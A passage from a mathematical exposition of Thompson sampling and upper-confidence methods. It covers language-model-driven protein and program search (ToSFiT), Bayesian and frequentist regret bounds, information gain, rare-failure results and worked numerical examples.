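Even LITE has to visit every option, which is impossible for proteins. There are 20 amino acids, so a chain of 100 has $20^{100}$ possible sequences, and a sequence has no slope to climb. Menet and colleagues call their language-model method for such problems ToSFiT. Let $\pi_x$ be the probability that the model generates candidate $x$. Training aims to maximise the average, over generated candidates, of

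$$\mu_x+\sqrt{2\ln(1/\pi_x)}\;\sigma_x.$$

This is again an upper-confidence score with a larger multiplier for rarer candidates: 1.2 at a probability of 50% and 3.0 at 1%. The mean and standard deviation come from a Gaussian process that compares candidates by numerical features, such as a protein model's internal representation of the sequence. Each round has four steps:

1. Update the Gaussian process with the results so far.
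2. Generate 16 candidates with the language model.
3. Score each candidate, compare it with the average of the other 15, and adjust the model's weights so that candidates with above-average scores become more likely.
4. Evaluate one or more of the candidates and record the results.

There is no need to maximise over the set of sequences. Another advantage is that a language model trained on real proteins already generates plausible ones.

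Menet and colleagues tested ToSFiT on three tasks, with 25 random seeds each. In the first, the model answered a question about resetting a password, and the reward was the answer's similarity to a hidden reference. In the second, it designed proteins for heat stability, which a formula predicted from the sequence. In the third, it wrote programs for six-qubit quantum circuits that should produce low-energy states. ToSFiT found the best solutions on all three tasks against seven alternatives, which included evolutionary search and reinforcement learning without an uncertainty bonus. Ordinary Thompson sampling on a fixed pool of 1,000 generated candidates improved quickly but couldn't find solutions outside the pool. The seven alternatives did not include GP-UCB, so the experiment doesn't show whether Thompson sampling is better than an upper-confidence rule in such spaces.

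In the protein task, adjusting the model added a modest 19% to the time spent generating candidates. A round with 16 candidates took 1.29 seconds on one graphics processor, of which generating them took 1.08 seconds and adjusting the model took 0.21.

The identity holds only approximately. The distribution that maximises the training objective only approximates the distribution of the optimum, and the language model lags behind that maximising distribution because each round changes the weights only a little. Menet and colleagues prove a regret bound with an extra term for this lag. If the lag never shrinks, the extra term grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and the bound no longer guarantees that the average regret falls to zero.

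With a high learning rate, the model improved quickly at first, but then lost its initial knowledge and stopped improving. Results were also much worse when Menet and colleagues gave the model a poorer starting point by removing the number of qubits from the instructions for the circuit task. In theory, the method can still work with a poor starting model, but it needs more training in each round to keep the proposals close to the posterior.

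## Regret theorems that average over the prior

When the laboratory draws exactly from its posterior, the recipe it tests next has the same distribution as the optimum, given the results so far. Russo and Van Roy used this identity to prove bounds on Bayesian regret, which is regret averaged over the prior. These bounds assume that the laboratory's prior is correct. Bounding regret under a wrong prior, or for one fixed function, requires separate theorems.

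### Adding and subtracting an upper bound

Suppose that before round $t$ the laboratory computes a number $U_t(x)$ for every recipe from the data $D$ it has so far. This could be the GP-UCB score, for example. Once the data are fixed, so is $U_t$. The chosen recipe $x_t$ and the optimum $x^*$ have the same distribution given the data, so $U_t$ has the same average at both:

$$\mathbb{E}[U_t(x_t)\mid D]=\mathbb{E}[U_t(x^*)\mid D].$$

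The expected loss in round $t$ is $\mathbb{E}[f(x^*)-f(x_t)\mid D]$. Adding $U_t(x_t)$ and subtracting $U_t(x^*)$ inside the brackets changes nothing on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x^*)-f(x_t)\mid D]=\mathbb{E}[f(x^*)-U_t(x^*)+U_t(x_t)-f(x_t)\mid D].$$

Grouping the terms by recipe, averaging over the data and summing over the rounds gives Russo and Van Roy's decomposition:

$$\text{Bayesian regret}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\bigl[\underbrace{U_t(x_t)-f(x_t)}_{\text{width}}\bigr]+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\bigl[\underbrace{f(x^*)-U_t(x^*)}_{\text{miss}}\bigr].$$

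The width is how far $U_t$ exceeds the true strength of the tested recipe, and it usually shrinks as tests accumulate. The miss is positive only if $U_t$ is below the true strength of the best recipe, which is rare if $U_t$ is a good upper bound.

The earlier pair of uncorrelated recipes, with means 1.0 and 0.8 and standard deviations 0.2 and 0.6, shows how the two terms balance. Let $U_t$ be the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation:

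| Multiple | Expected width | Expected miss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 1.5 | 0.53 | −0.29 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 1.05 | −0.81 | 0.24 |

The sum is always 0.24, the expected loss under Thompson sampling, because the multiple appears only in the proof and the laboratory did not use it to choose a recipe.

For an upper-confidence method, let $\bar x_t$ be the recipe with the highest $U_t$. Then $U_t(\bar x_t)$ is at least $U_t(x^*)$, and so

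$$f(x^*)-f(\bar x_t)\le\bigl[U_t(\bar x_t)-f(\bar x_t)\bigr]+\bigl[f(x^*)-U_t(x^*)\bigr].$$

The right side has the same form, but here $U_t$ also determines which recipe the laboratory tests. With a multiple of 1.5, the laboratory tests recipe 2, which has an expected loss of 0.36, and the inequality gives a limit of 0.61. With a multiple of 3, it still tests recipe 2, but the limit rises to 0.99.

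The guarantee for an upper-confidence method therefore depends on which bound the experimenter uses. The decomposition for Thompson sampling holds for every $U_t$, so a mathematician can choose the one that gives the best result, even if it is too complicated to compute in an experiment. Russo and Van Roy suggest this is the main reason Thompson sampling did better than several upper-confidence methods in their simulations.

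This doesn't prove that Thompson sampling has lower regret than a well-tuned upper-confidence method. In the example, an upper-confidence method with a multiple below 0.5 selects recipe 1 and has an expected loss of 0.16 in that round.

### Why regret grows like the square root of time

For a finite list of $n$ options with rewards between 0 and 1, Russo and Van Roy take $U_t$ to be an option's average observed reward plus $\sqrt{(2+6\ln T)/N}$, where $N$ is the number of times it has had a turn. They cap $U_t$ at 1. The width then falls roughly as $1/\sqrt N$. Over $N$ turns, the sum $1+1/\sqrt2+\dots+1/\sqrt N$ is at most $2\sqrt N$. The total over all options is largest when each has $T/n$ turns, which gives $2\sqrt{nT}$. After handling the constants and the rare misses, they obtain, for $T>n$,

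$$\text{Bayesian regret}\le 2n+4\sqrt{nT(2+6\ln T)}.$$

This limit holds for any prior, including one under which the options are related, but its constants are large. For three adverts and 10,000 visitors, the limit is about 5,250 lost clicks, which is almost useless. For a million visitors it is about 64,000, or 6.4% of the showings. The result is more useful for describing how the loss grows with the number of visitors than for estimating the loss in a short experiment.

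The number of options $n$ is inside the square root, so this argument fails for an alloy with infinitely many recipes. We have to assume something about how the recipes are related. Russo and Van Roy give the extreme case of a function that is 1 at a single unknown point between 0 and 1 and 0 everywhere else. If the point is equally likely to be anywhere, no method has any chance of hitting it, so every method has a regret of $T$.

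### Maximum information gain

With a Gaussian process, a test of one recipe is informative about similar ones. Srinivas and colleagues measured how much the laboratory can learn by the information gain, which is the reduction in the entropy of the objective function. Entropy here uses natural logarithms. If the laboratory tests $x_1,\dots,x_T$, the information gain is

$$\frac12\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln\!\left(1+\frac{\sigma_{t-1}^2(x_t)}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

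where $\sigma_{t-1}^2(x_t)$ is the posterior variance just before the test and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. A test of an uncertain recipe adds a lot, and a test of a well-known recipe adds little. The maximum information gain, $\gamma_T$, is the largest value of this sum for any choice of $T$ tests. The variances don't depend on the results, so $\gamma_T$ is fixed before the experiment starts.

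The earlier pair of recipes has prior variance 1, covariance 1/2 and noise variance 1. A first test of recipe 1 gains $\tfrac12\ln2=0.35$ nats of information. A second test of recipe 1 gains only 0.20, because the recipe's variance has fallen to 0.5. Recipe 2 still has variance 0.875, so testing it instead gains 0.31. The best plan for two tests is therefore one of each, which gives $\gamma_2=0.35+0.31=0.66$.

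The GP-TS bound follows from the decomposition. For a list of $n$ recipes with prior variance at most 1, the steps are:

1. Let $U_t(x)=\mu_{t-1}(x)+\beta_t^{1/2}\sigma_{t-1}(x)$, with $\beta_t=2\ln\bigl((t^2+1)n/\sqrt{2\pi}\bigr)$.
2. Bound the miss. For any one recipe, the expected amount by which $f(x)$ exceeds $U_t(x)$ is at most $1/((t^2+1)n)$. The optimum could be any of the $n$ recipes, so add up all $n$ limits, which gives $1/(t^2+1)$. The total over all rounds is about 1, however long the experiment lasts.
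3. Compute the expected width. Given the data, the chosen recipe is independent of $f$, so the average of $f(x_t)$ equals the average of the posterior mean there. The expected width is therefore the average of $\beta_t^{1/2}\sigma_{t-1}(x_t)$.
4. Apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the sum of $T$ numbers is at most $\sqrt T$ times the square root of the sum of their squares. The total width is at most $\sqrt{T\beta_T\sum_t\sigma_{t-1}^2(x_t)}$.
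5. Replace the variances with information. When variances are at most 1, their sum is at most $2\gamma_T/\ln(1+\sigma^{-2})$.

Together these give

$$\text{Bayesian regret}\le1+\sqrt{\frac{2\,T\,\beta_T\,\gamma_T}{\ln(1+\sigma^{-2})}},$$

which is of order $\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$ apart from logarithms. The laboratory can expect a large loss only when it tests a recipe with a large posterior variance, and such a test is informative. Since the total information is limited, so is the total loss.

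If the kernel meets certain smoothness conditions, the argument can be extended to a continuous range of recipes using a fine grid. GP-UCB has a bound of the same order, so this theory gives no reason to prefer either rule.

The bound is useful only if $\gamma_T$ grows more slowly than $T$. Takeno and Iwazaki list the known rates for $d$ inputs. Apart from constants, $\gamma_T$ grows at most like $d\ln T$ for linear functions and $(\ln T)^{d+1}$ for the squared exponential kernel. For a Matérn kernel with smoothness $\nu$, it grows at most like $T^{d/(2\nu+d)}$ times a power of $\ln T$. With $\nu=2.5$ and six inputs, the regret bound grows roughly like $T^{0.77}$. Running a hundred times as many tests would then reduce the bound on average regret by a factor of only about 3, compared with 10 if the regret bound were of order $\sqrt T$.

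### The information ratio

Russo and Van Roy point out that the maximum information gain, $\gamma_T$, ignores the prior mean. It is therefore the same whether the laboratory is almost sure which recipe is best or has no idea. For this reason, Russo and Van Roy developed a second proof based only on uncertainty about the optimum.

The proof uses the ratio that information-directed sampling minimises. Let $r_t$ be the expected loss in round $t$ under Thompson sampling, given the data, and let $I_t$ be the expected reduction in the entropy of the distribution of the optimum. The information ratio is

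$$\Gamma_t=\frac{r_t^2}{I_t}.$$

If this ratio never exceeds some number $\Gamma$, then $r_t\le\sqrt{\Gamma I_t}$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the total expected loss is at most $\sqrt{\Gamma T}$ times the square root of the total expected information. That total cannot exceed the starting entropy $H$, because nobody can remove more uncertainty than there was. So

$$\text{Bayesian regret}\le\sqrt{\Gamma HT}.$$

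The ratio stays small because Thompson sampling chooses each option with the probability $p_x$ that it is best. This lets us write the expected loss as

$$r_t=\sum_x p_x\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\text{reward of }x\mid x\text{ is best}]-\mathbb{E}[\text{reward of }x]\bigr).$$

The loss is large only if knowing that an option is best would greatly change its predicted reward. In that case, the option's actual reward is good evidence about whether it is best.

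If rewards stay within a range of width 1, Russo and Van Roy prove that $\Gamma$ is at most $n/2$ for any list of $n$ options. When the mean reward is a linear function of $d$ known features, the limit falls to $d/2$, however many options there are, which gives

$$\text{Bayesian regret}\le\sqrt{\frac{HdT}{2}}.$$

The limit on $\Gamma$ can be loose, as the example of the two medical treatments shows. The expected loss for the first patient is 0.12 cures. One result from the new treatment reduces the entropy by 0.126 on average, and the doctors use that treatment 40% of the time, so the expected information is 0.050 and the ratio is $0.12^2/0.050$, or about 0.29. The theorem's limit is $n/2=1$, which with $H=0.673$ and 1,000 patients gives the earlier figure of 26 lost cures.

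Now suppose that there are 100 options, each described by 10 features, and the experiment lasts 10,000 rounds. If all options are equally likely to be the best, $H=\ln100=4.61$ and the bound is $\sqrt{4.61\times10\times10{,}000/2}$, or about 480. If one option has a 90% chance of being the best and the other 99 share the remaining 10% equally, then

$$H=-0.9\ln0.9-0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{99}\approx0.785,$$

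and the bound falls to about 198. The table compares this with two extreme cases, one in which the options may be unrelated and one in which each round reveals what every option would have earned.

| What a test reveals | Limit on $\Gamma$ | Equal probabilities | 90% on one option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibly only the tested option | 50 | 1,517 | 626 |
| A linear function of 10 features | 5 | 480 | 198 |
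| Every option | 0.5 | 152 | 63 |

The experimenter runs the same algorithm in all three cases and doesn't need to calculate $\Gamma$ or $H$. In the last column, always choosing the favourite could lose as much as 1,000, because there is a 10% chance that it is the wrong option, and each round could then lose up to 1.

For three adverts with equal prior probabilities and 10,000 visitors, the bound is 128 lost clicks, far below the 5,250 from the earlier argument.

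Qu and colleagues use the same reasoning without a time limit. The expected squared values of $r_t$ sum to at most $2n\sigma^2H$ over all rounds, where $\sigma$ measures the spread of the noise. This bound is 0.673 in the treatment example, so the expected loss is 0.1 or more in at most 67 rounds on average, even if the trial never ends.

An upper limit on regret doesn't show whether another method could do much better. In 2014 Russo and Van Roy knew of no general lower limits that depended on the prior. *The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making* (2026) gives one for cases where a scientific model recommends an option before the experiment begins. This lower limit depends on the entropy that remains after the recommendation, and Thompson sampling's regret is within a factor of order $\sqrt{\ln n}$ of it. In the paper's dosing example, the recommendation reduces the entropy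 from 2.08 to 1.31. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a learner without the recommendation may need up to 1.59 times as many wrongly dosed treatment cycles to reach the same average regret.

### Infinitely many options

The entropy $H$ of the optimum is a poor measure when there are very many options. Dividing a temperature range more finely creates more candidates for the optimum, so $H$ keeps growing although the practical problem hardly changes. If the optimum has a continuous distribution, $H$ is infinite.

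Dong and Van Roy replace the exact optimum with a coarser target. They divide the possible functions into groups, so that choosing the best option for one function when another in its group is true loses at most $\varepsilon$ per round. The regret bound over $T$ rounds then has one term for learning the right group and another, $\varepsilon T$, for the remaining error. In a linear problem whose options and parameters lie in a $d$-dimensional ball of radius 1, about $(1/\varepsilon+1)^d$ groups are enough.

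With 10 features and 10,000 rounds, a tolerance of 0.071 balances the terms well. There are about $6\times10^{11}$ groups, but only the logarithm of that number matters. Learning the group contributes about 1,170 to the bound and the tolerance contributes about 710, for a total near 1,900. This is much worse than 480 for a list of 100 options, but it holds for any number of options. Dong and Van Roy's general bound is

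$$d\sqrt{T\ln\!\left(3+\frac{3\sqrt{2T}}{d}\right)},$$

which is within a factor of order $\sqrt{\ln T}$ of the best that any method can guarantee on the hardest linear problems.

Clicks need a different argument because a click probability is not a linear function of an advert's features. A common model applies an S-shaped logistic curve to a linear score. Earlier bounds grew exponentially with the steepness of the curve, although a steeper curve often makes good adverts easier to tell from bad ones. In *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Logistic Bandits* (2024), Gouverneur, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues prove a bound that grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the steepness. With 10 features and 10,000 rounds, increasing the steepness from 1 to 10 raises their bound by 12%, whereas an exponential bound would rise by a factor of about 8,000. They also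 found that an earlier proof for this model mistakenly combined a limit on the ordinary information ratio with a theorem that needs a limit on a different ratio.

*Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) also improves the bound for vague priors when the function is linear and both the prior and the noise are normal. It splits the regret into a start-up term proportional to the prior's standard deviation and a later term of order $\sigma d\sqrt T$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Apart from logarithms, the later term does not depend on the width of the prior.

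### Rare failures

A bound on average regret does not rule out a small chance of very large regret. For example, the average is 100 if regret is 10,000 with probability 1% and zero otherwise. Someone who runs a single experiment may prefer a bound that holds with probability $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is a small failure probability.

If the average regret is at most $B$, then by Markov's inequality the regret exceeds $B/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. For a failure probability of 1%, this bound is $100B$. GP-UCB has a much better guarantee, which grows only with the logarithm of $1/\delta$. Takeno and Iwazaki proved that GP-TS cannot match it in general.

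Their counterexample is the correlated pair from the information-gain calculation, whose prior means are both 0. Suppose that recipe 1 has strength 5, which is extremely unlikely under this prior, and that recipe 2 is even stronger. If the laboratory happens to start with recipe 1, the results are excellent. They also raise the estimate for recipe 2, but only by half as much. After many tests of recipe 1, the laboratory knows that its strength is about 5, while recipe 2 has posterior mean 2.5 and variance 0.75. The posterior probability that recipe 2 is better is

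$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{2.5-5}{\sqrt{0.75}}\right)\approx0.002.$$

Further tests of recipe 1 barely change this number, because the laboratory has already learned almost all it can about recipe 2 from testing recipe 1. Thompson sampling therefore takes about 500 more rounds, on average, to try recipe 2. GP-UCB with the growing multiplier from the derivation above would try it in about round 27, if the noise averages out.

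The laboratory's reluctance is reasonable on average, since recipe 2 really is worse in 99.8% of such cases. It is costly only in the remaining 0.2%. Takeno and Iwazaki make recipe 1 stronger still, so that the laboratory is likely to test nothing else for half the experiment. They prove that

$$\Pr(R_T\ge T/2)\ge\frac{c}{T^{17}}$$

for some positive constant $c$. If we set $\delta=c/T^{17}$, then $\ln(1/\delta)$ is only about $17\ln T$. A guarantee that was logarithmic in $1/\delta$ and of order $\sqrt T$ would therefore rule out a regret of $T/2$ in a long experiment, which contradicts the theorem.

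The exponent of 17 makes this limitation almost purely theoretical. For 100 rounds, $1/T^{17}$ is $10^{-34}$. The proof uses generous thresholds, and a rough calculation with the smallest ones that work gives an exponent of about 4, but $1/T^4$ is still only one in a hundred million for 100 rounds. Takeno and Iwazaki say the result doesn't necessarily mean that GP-TS is unstable in practice. They also expect other methods to have the same problem if they have no setting that promotes exploration. Their proof builds on an earlier one for GP-UCB with a multiplier that never grows.

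Two 2025 papers by Jasmine Bayrooti and colleagues report a logarithmic guarantee for Thompson sampling, which appears to conflict with the two-recipe theorem. Their proof adapts a technique for a fixed objective function. One step compares the uncertainty at a particular point with an average over a set of points. Takeno and Iwazaki suspect that this comparison can fail when the objective function is random, because the set and the point then depend on that function. Their explanation is a conjecture, but the two-recipe theorem has a complete proof, so the logarithmic guarantee cannot hold for plain GP-TS in general. Takeno and Iwazaki believe that a modified algorithm could achieve it, such as one with variance inflation, which widens the posterior before each draw.

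For unmodified GP-TS, Takeno and Iwazaki improve the guarantee by bounding the average of the squared regret. This average is of order $T\gamma_T\ln T$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ the regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{T\gamma_T\ln T}{\delta}}.$$

A failure probability of 1% now multiplies the bound by 10 instead of 100, and one of 0.01% multiplies it by 100 instead of 10,000. Nobody has shown whether $1/\sqrt\delta$ is the best possible dependence.

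### Near the peak

Takeno and Iwazaki also study lenient regret, which counts only the rounds in which the loss is at least some tolerance $\Delta$. This suits a laboratory that would be content with a nearly optimal recipe. For the squared exponential kernel on a continuous space, they prove that the expected number of such rounds under GP-TS is at most of order

$$\frac{d\ln(dT)\,(\ln T)^{d+1}}{\Delta^2}.$$

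These are the first bounds on expected lenient regret for any Bayesian optimisation method. When $T$ rises from a thousand to a million, the bound rises 8-fold with one input but about 230-fold with six. The bound eventually grows very slowly, but the guarantee is much weaker when there are many inputs.

The same idea improves the bound on ordinary regret. The maximum information gain $\gamma_T$ covers the whole search region, but after a while most tests are close to the optimum, and there is less to learn from this smaller region. Iwazaki first used this argument for GP-UCB in *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* (2025) and asked whether it would work for GP-TS.

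Takeno and Iwazaki prove that, with high probability, the total regret of Thompson sampling is of order $\sqrt T\ln T$ for the squared exponential kernel, and $\sqrt T$ apart from logarithms for Matérn kernels with $\nu$ above 2. For $\nu=2.5$ and six inputs, this lowers the exponent of $T$ from 0.77 to 0.5. They group the rounds by the size of the loss. Near a typical peak, the function falls at least as fast as a parabola, so a small loss means that the tested point is close to the optimum. They then bound the regret in each group using the smaller information gain for that neighbourhood.

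The new proof also covers more cases for GP-UCB. Iwazaki's original theorem required $2\nu+d\le\nu^2$, which for $\nu=2.5$ allows only one input dimension. The new proof requires only $\nu>2$, although this still excludes the popular values 1/2 and 3/2. The hidden constants depend on how sharp the highest peak is and how far it rises above the others, so the bound may be weak for a function with two nearly equal peaks. Both rules now have regret of order $\sqrt T$ on these problems, up to logarithmic factors, but only GP-UCB has the logarithmic guarantee against rare failures.

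### When the aim is a good sample

Sometimes the aim is to produce a varied set of good options rather than to find the single best one. A chemist may want many different promising molecules, and a language model should give varied answers. *The Tilted Sampling Problem* (Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh, 2026) analyses both rules for this aim. The target is to choose each option $x$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda f(x)}$, so better options come up more often, and a larger $\lambda$ concentrates the choices on the best ones. For two recipes with strengths 1.0 and 0.8 and $\lambda=5$, the target probabilities are 73% and 27%.

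In the upper-confidence version, the experimenter replaces $f$ with the upper bound $U_t$ and samples the next point in proportion to $e^{\lambda U_t(x)}$. The Thompson version uses one posterior draw $g$ in place of $U_t$, so the experimenter samples in proportion to $e^{\lambda g(x)}$. As $\lambda$ grows, these approach the ordinary rules of maximising $U_t$ and maximising $g$.

Sampling regret measures how far the experimenter's distribution is from the target distribution. In each round, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, divided by $\lambda$. This equals the shortfall in a score that rewards high values of $f$ and penalises moving away from a starting distribution.

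Small errors do much less harm under the new aim. Suppose the laboratory overestimates the difference between the two recipes by 0.1. It then uses probabilities of 82% and 18%, and its sampling regret is 0.0041. If the error is 0.05, the sampling regret drops to 0.0011, about a quarter as much. The sampling regret is roughly proportional to the square of the error.

In the earlier proof for a list of options, the widths fell as $1/\sqrt N$, so their sum grew as $\sqrt N$. The squared widths fall as $1/N$, so their sum grows only as $\ln N$. Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh therefore obtain bounds that grow logarithmically with $T$ for both rules in standard models, if $\lambda$ is fixed. The upper-confidence guarantee holds for a fixed function, while the Thompson guarantee averages over the prior. The Thompson proof again uses the fact that swapping the true function and the draw changes nothing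 on average.

The logarithmic bound is proportional to $\lambda$, so it becomes weak when the target is close to pure maximisation. Both rules also have a bound of order $\sqrt T$, ignoring logarithms, that doesn't depend on $\lambda$. In a simplified illustration, Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh give the bounds as $\lambda\ln T$ and $\sqrt{T\ln T}$, so for 10,000 rounds the logarithmic bound is smaller if $\lambda$ is below about 33. They prove no matching lower bound and run no experiments, and their theorems assume that the experimenter can sample exactly from the required probabilities.

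## Regret theorems for one fixed unknown function

A real alloy has one strength function, which may look nothing like a typical draw from the laboratory's prior. Frequentist theorems bound the regret for that one function. Its optimum $x^*$ is fixed, but Thompson sampling still picks $x_t$ at random, so $x^*$ and $x_t$ no longer have the same distribution. The Bayesian proof fails because it requires an upper bound to have the same average at both points.

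Takeno and Iwazaki's pair of correlated recipes shows the difficulty. Suppose the true strengths of recipes 1 and 2 are 5 and 5.1. Recipe 2 is then certainly the optimum, but after many tests of recipe 1 the laboratory tries recipe 2 only about once in 500 rounds.

### A minimum chance of optimism

Abeille and Lazaric (2016), in *Linear Thompson Sampling Revisited*, split the loss in each round into two parts:

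$$f(x^*)-f(x_t)=\bigl[f(x^*)-g(x_t)\bigr]+\bigl[g(x_t)-f(x_t)\bigr].$$

The second bracket is the error of the draw $g$ at the tested point. For linear models, the total of these errors stays small whichever points the laboratory tests, as long as the draws stay close to the estimates. The first bracket is the true maximum minus the draw's maximum. An upper-confidence method replaces $g$ with the upper-confidence curve, so this bracket is never positive while the confidence bounds hold. In the Bayesian setting it averages zero because the two maxima have the same distribution, but for a fixed function it can stay positive for a long time.

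Proofs for a fixed function usually replace the Bayesian argument with a minimum probability of optimism. A draw is optimistic if its peak is at least as high as $f(x^*)$. Suppose this happens with probability at least $p$ in every round in which the estimates are reasonably accurate. In an optimistic round the first bracket is zero or negative, so the loss is at most the error at the tested point. If that error is large, the laboratory knew little about the point and learns a lot by testing it. Abeille and Lazaric show that this information also limits the loss in later rounds when the draw is too low. Optimistic rounds are about $1/p$ rounds apart, so the regret bound gets worse as $p$ shrinks.

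Variance inflation raises $p$ by multiplying the posterior variance by a constant before each draw, leaving the mean unchanged. In the two-recipe example, recipe 2 has posterior mean 2.5, and multiplying its variance by 4 doubles its standard deviation from 0.87 to 1.73. A draw then exceeds recipe 1's strength of 5 with probability 7.5%, and the average wait falls from about 500 rounds to 13. However, the laboratory also tests inferior recipes more often after it has found the best one.

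### Independent options

With a short list of unrelated options, Thompson sampling needs no inflation. The benchmark is a lower limit that Lai and Robbins proved in 1985. It applies to any rule whose regret grows more slowly than every power of $T$ on every problem in the class. This condition excludes rules such as "always show advert 1", which has no regret when advert 1 happens to be the best. For yes/no rewards, let $p^*$ be the best success probability, let $p_a$ be that of an inferior option, and let $N_a(T)$ be the number of times the rule uses that option in $T$ rounds. Then

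$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac{\mathbb{E}[N_a(T)]}{\ln T}\ge\frac{1}{\mathrm{kl}(p_a,p^*)},\qquad \mathrm{kl}(p,q)=p\ln\frac pq+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

Suppose two adverts have click probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Then $\mathrm{kl}(0.4,0.6)$ is 0.081. If the second advert were slightly better than the first, the chance of $n$ showings that look like a rate of 0.4 would be roughly $e^{-0.081n}$. After 50 showings that is about 1.7%, which is too much risk for a site with a million visitors to come. It falls to one in a million after $\ln(10^6)/0.081 \approx 170$ showings, which lose 34 clicks on average. An advert with a click probability of 0.5 is harder to tell from the best one, so it needs about 680 showings and loses 68 clicks on average.

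From 2012 onward, Shipra Agrawal and Navin Goyal, and separately Emilie Kaufmann and colleagues, analysed Thompson sampling for yes/no rewards. According to Russo and Van Roy's summary, the rule is asymptotically optimal for these problems, so it attains the Lai–Robbins limit. The classic upper-confidence formula does not attain this limit. Its bonus $\sqrt{2\ln t/n}$ stays above the gap of 0.2 until the inferior advert has been shown about 690 times. KL-UCB, a later upper-confidence method that computes its bounds from the function $\mathrm{kl}$, does attain the limit.

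Han (2026), in *Thompson Sampling*, gives a calculation that explains the logarithm. Suppose that rewards have normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that an inferior option is worse than the best by $\Delta$. Once the site knows the best option well, it tries the inferior one roughly when that option's draw exceeds the best mean. After $n$ tries, this has probability $\Phi(-\sqrt n\,\Delta/\sigma)$. With $\Delta=0.5$ and $\sigma=1$, the probability is 2.3% after 16 tries, so the next try comes about 44 rounds later. After 64 tries the wait is about 32,000 rounds. The waits grow exponentially, so the number of tries grows logarithmically, and Han proves that

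$$\frac{N_a(T)}{2\sigma^2\ln T/\Delta^2}\to1$$

in probability. The denominator is the Lai–Robbins limit for normal rewards. For 10,000 rounds it is 74 tries, although a more exact version of Han's formula gives 55, so the approximation is still rough at that length.

Earlier results concerned the average number of tries, but Han's theorem concerns the number in a typical run, which can be very different. Han shows that if the experimenter replaces the normal distribution with a suitable one with thinner tails, the typical number of tries can grow as slowly as one likes. This is consistent with Lai and Robbins, whose limit applies to the average. In rare runs, the best option has an unlucky start and the experimenter almost never returns to it, and the huge losses in those runs dominate the average.

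These results depend on the gap between the best option and the others. A continuous range of recipes always contains some that are almost as good as the best, so the gap is zero and the bounds are uninformative. Linear and Gaussian-process models need a different kind of theorem.

### The extra factor in linear models

Suppose an alloy's strength is a weighted sum of the amounts of $d$ additives, with weights the laboratory doesn't know. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the best upper-confidence methods have regret of order $d\sqrt T$, and no method can do better on the hardest linear problems. The general bound for Thompson sampling is of order $d\sqrt{dT}$ and holds only for a version with inflated variance. With 100 additives, this bound is ten times as large as the one for upper-confidence methods.

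The factor $\sqrt d$ allows for the worst direction of the estimation error. With 100 unknown weights, each off by about one posterior standard deviation, the combined error has length about $\sqrt{100}=10$ standard deviations. If it points in a random direction, the estimated strength of the best recipe is off by only about one standard deviation. But the laboratory chose its tests in response to earlier results, so the proof has to allow for an error that lies entirely along the best recipe's direction and makes its estimated strength ten standard deviations too low. An ordinary draw deviates in a random direction, so it would make up for this with probability $\Phi(-10)$, about $8\times10^{-24}$. If the laboratory multiplies the standard deviation by 10, and so the variance by 100, the probability rises to $\Phi(-1)$, or 16%.

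Hamidi and Bayati (2020), in *On Worst-case Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling*, give a regret bound that shows the trade-off. Let $\iota$ be the multiplier on the standard deviation. With an error of length $\sqrt d$, their bound is of order $d\sqrt T\times\iota/\sqrt p$, apart from logarithms. For 100 weights and the worst direction of error, the last factor is:

| Multiplier $\iota$ | Chance of optimism $p$ | $\iota/\sqrt p$ |
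|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8\times10^{-24}$ | $4\times10^{11}$ |
| 3 | 0.04% | 145 |
| 5 | 2.3% | 33 |
| 10 | 16% | 25 |
| 20 | 31% | 36 |

A multiplier near $\sqrt d$ gives nearly the smallest bound. Abeille and Lazaric add that the draws need not come from a posterior. Any distribution works if it reaches far enough from the estimate in every direction with a fixed probability and rarely goes much further. A uniform distribution on a ball of the right size is one example.

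### Traps for the ordinary rule

The table gives upper bounds, which don't show whether ordinary Thompson sampling can fail. Hamidi and Bayati prove that it can if its prior or assumed noise level is wrong.

One of their examples is an alloy with 300 additives. Each additive truly adds 1 unit of strength per unit of weight, but the laboratory's prior gives each effect mean 0 and variance 1. The laboratory has three choices. It can leave the alloy unchanged. It can remove 0.1 units of each of the first 100 additives, which lowers the alloy's strength by 10. Or it can do that and also add 0.1 units of each of the other 200, which raises the strength by 10 overall.

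With probability 1/4, the laboratory starts with the plain removal. If the noise variance is 1 and the result is −10, the posterior mean for the removal becomes −5. The third choice includes the same removal, so its posterior mean also falls to −5, with variance 2.5. A posterior draw for it exceeds 0 with probability $\Phi(-5/1.58)$, about 0.0008. In almost every round, the laboratory leaves the alloy unchanged and learns nothing, so this probability stays the same. The average wait for a draw above 0 is about 1,300 rounds, at a loss of 10 per round. With 1,200 additives and the amounts scaled to match, the wait is about 8 billion rounds. An upper-confidence method avoids this wait if its confidence set contains the true effects, because the third choice then has an upper value of at least 10.

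A careful laboratory would notice this particular mistake. Its model predicted a result of 0 with a standard deviation of 1.4, and the first test came out seven standard deviations away. Hamidi and Bayati's other example is harder to detect, because the data are *better* than the model assumes. The laboratory takes additives in pairs, tests each additive once, and then retests whichever one has the higher draw. It assumes noise with variance 1, but the measurements are exact. Because of the assumed noise, its estimate after one test is only half the measured effect, and a retest raises this to two thirds. The retested additives tend to have positive effects, so this correction pushes the estimates up on average. (If the noise were as large as assumed, lucky first measurements would cancel the bias.)

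The bias is only 0.054 per pair. But suppose the laboratory has 10,000 pairs and can then choose between no change and a recipe that subtracts 0.01 units of every additive. The biases add up, so the estimate for this recipe averages −5.4, about six posterior standard deviations below zero. The recipe is actually as likely to help as to harm, but the laboratory will almost never try it even when it would help.

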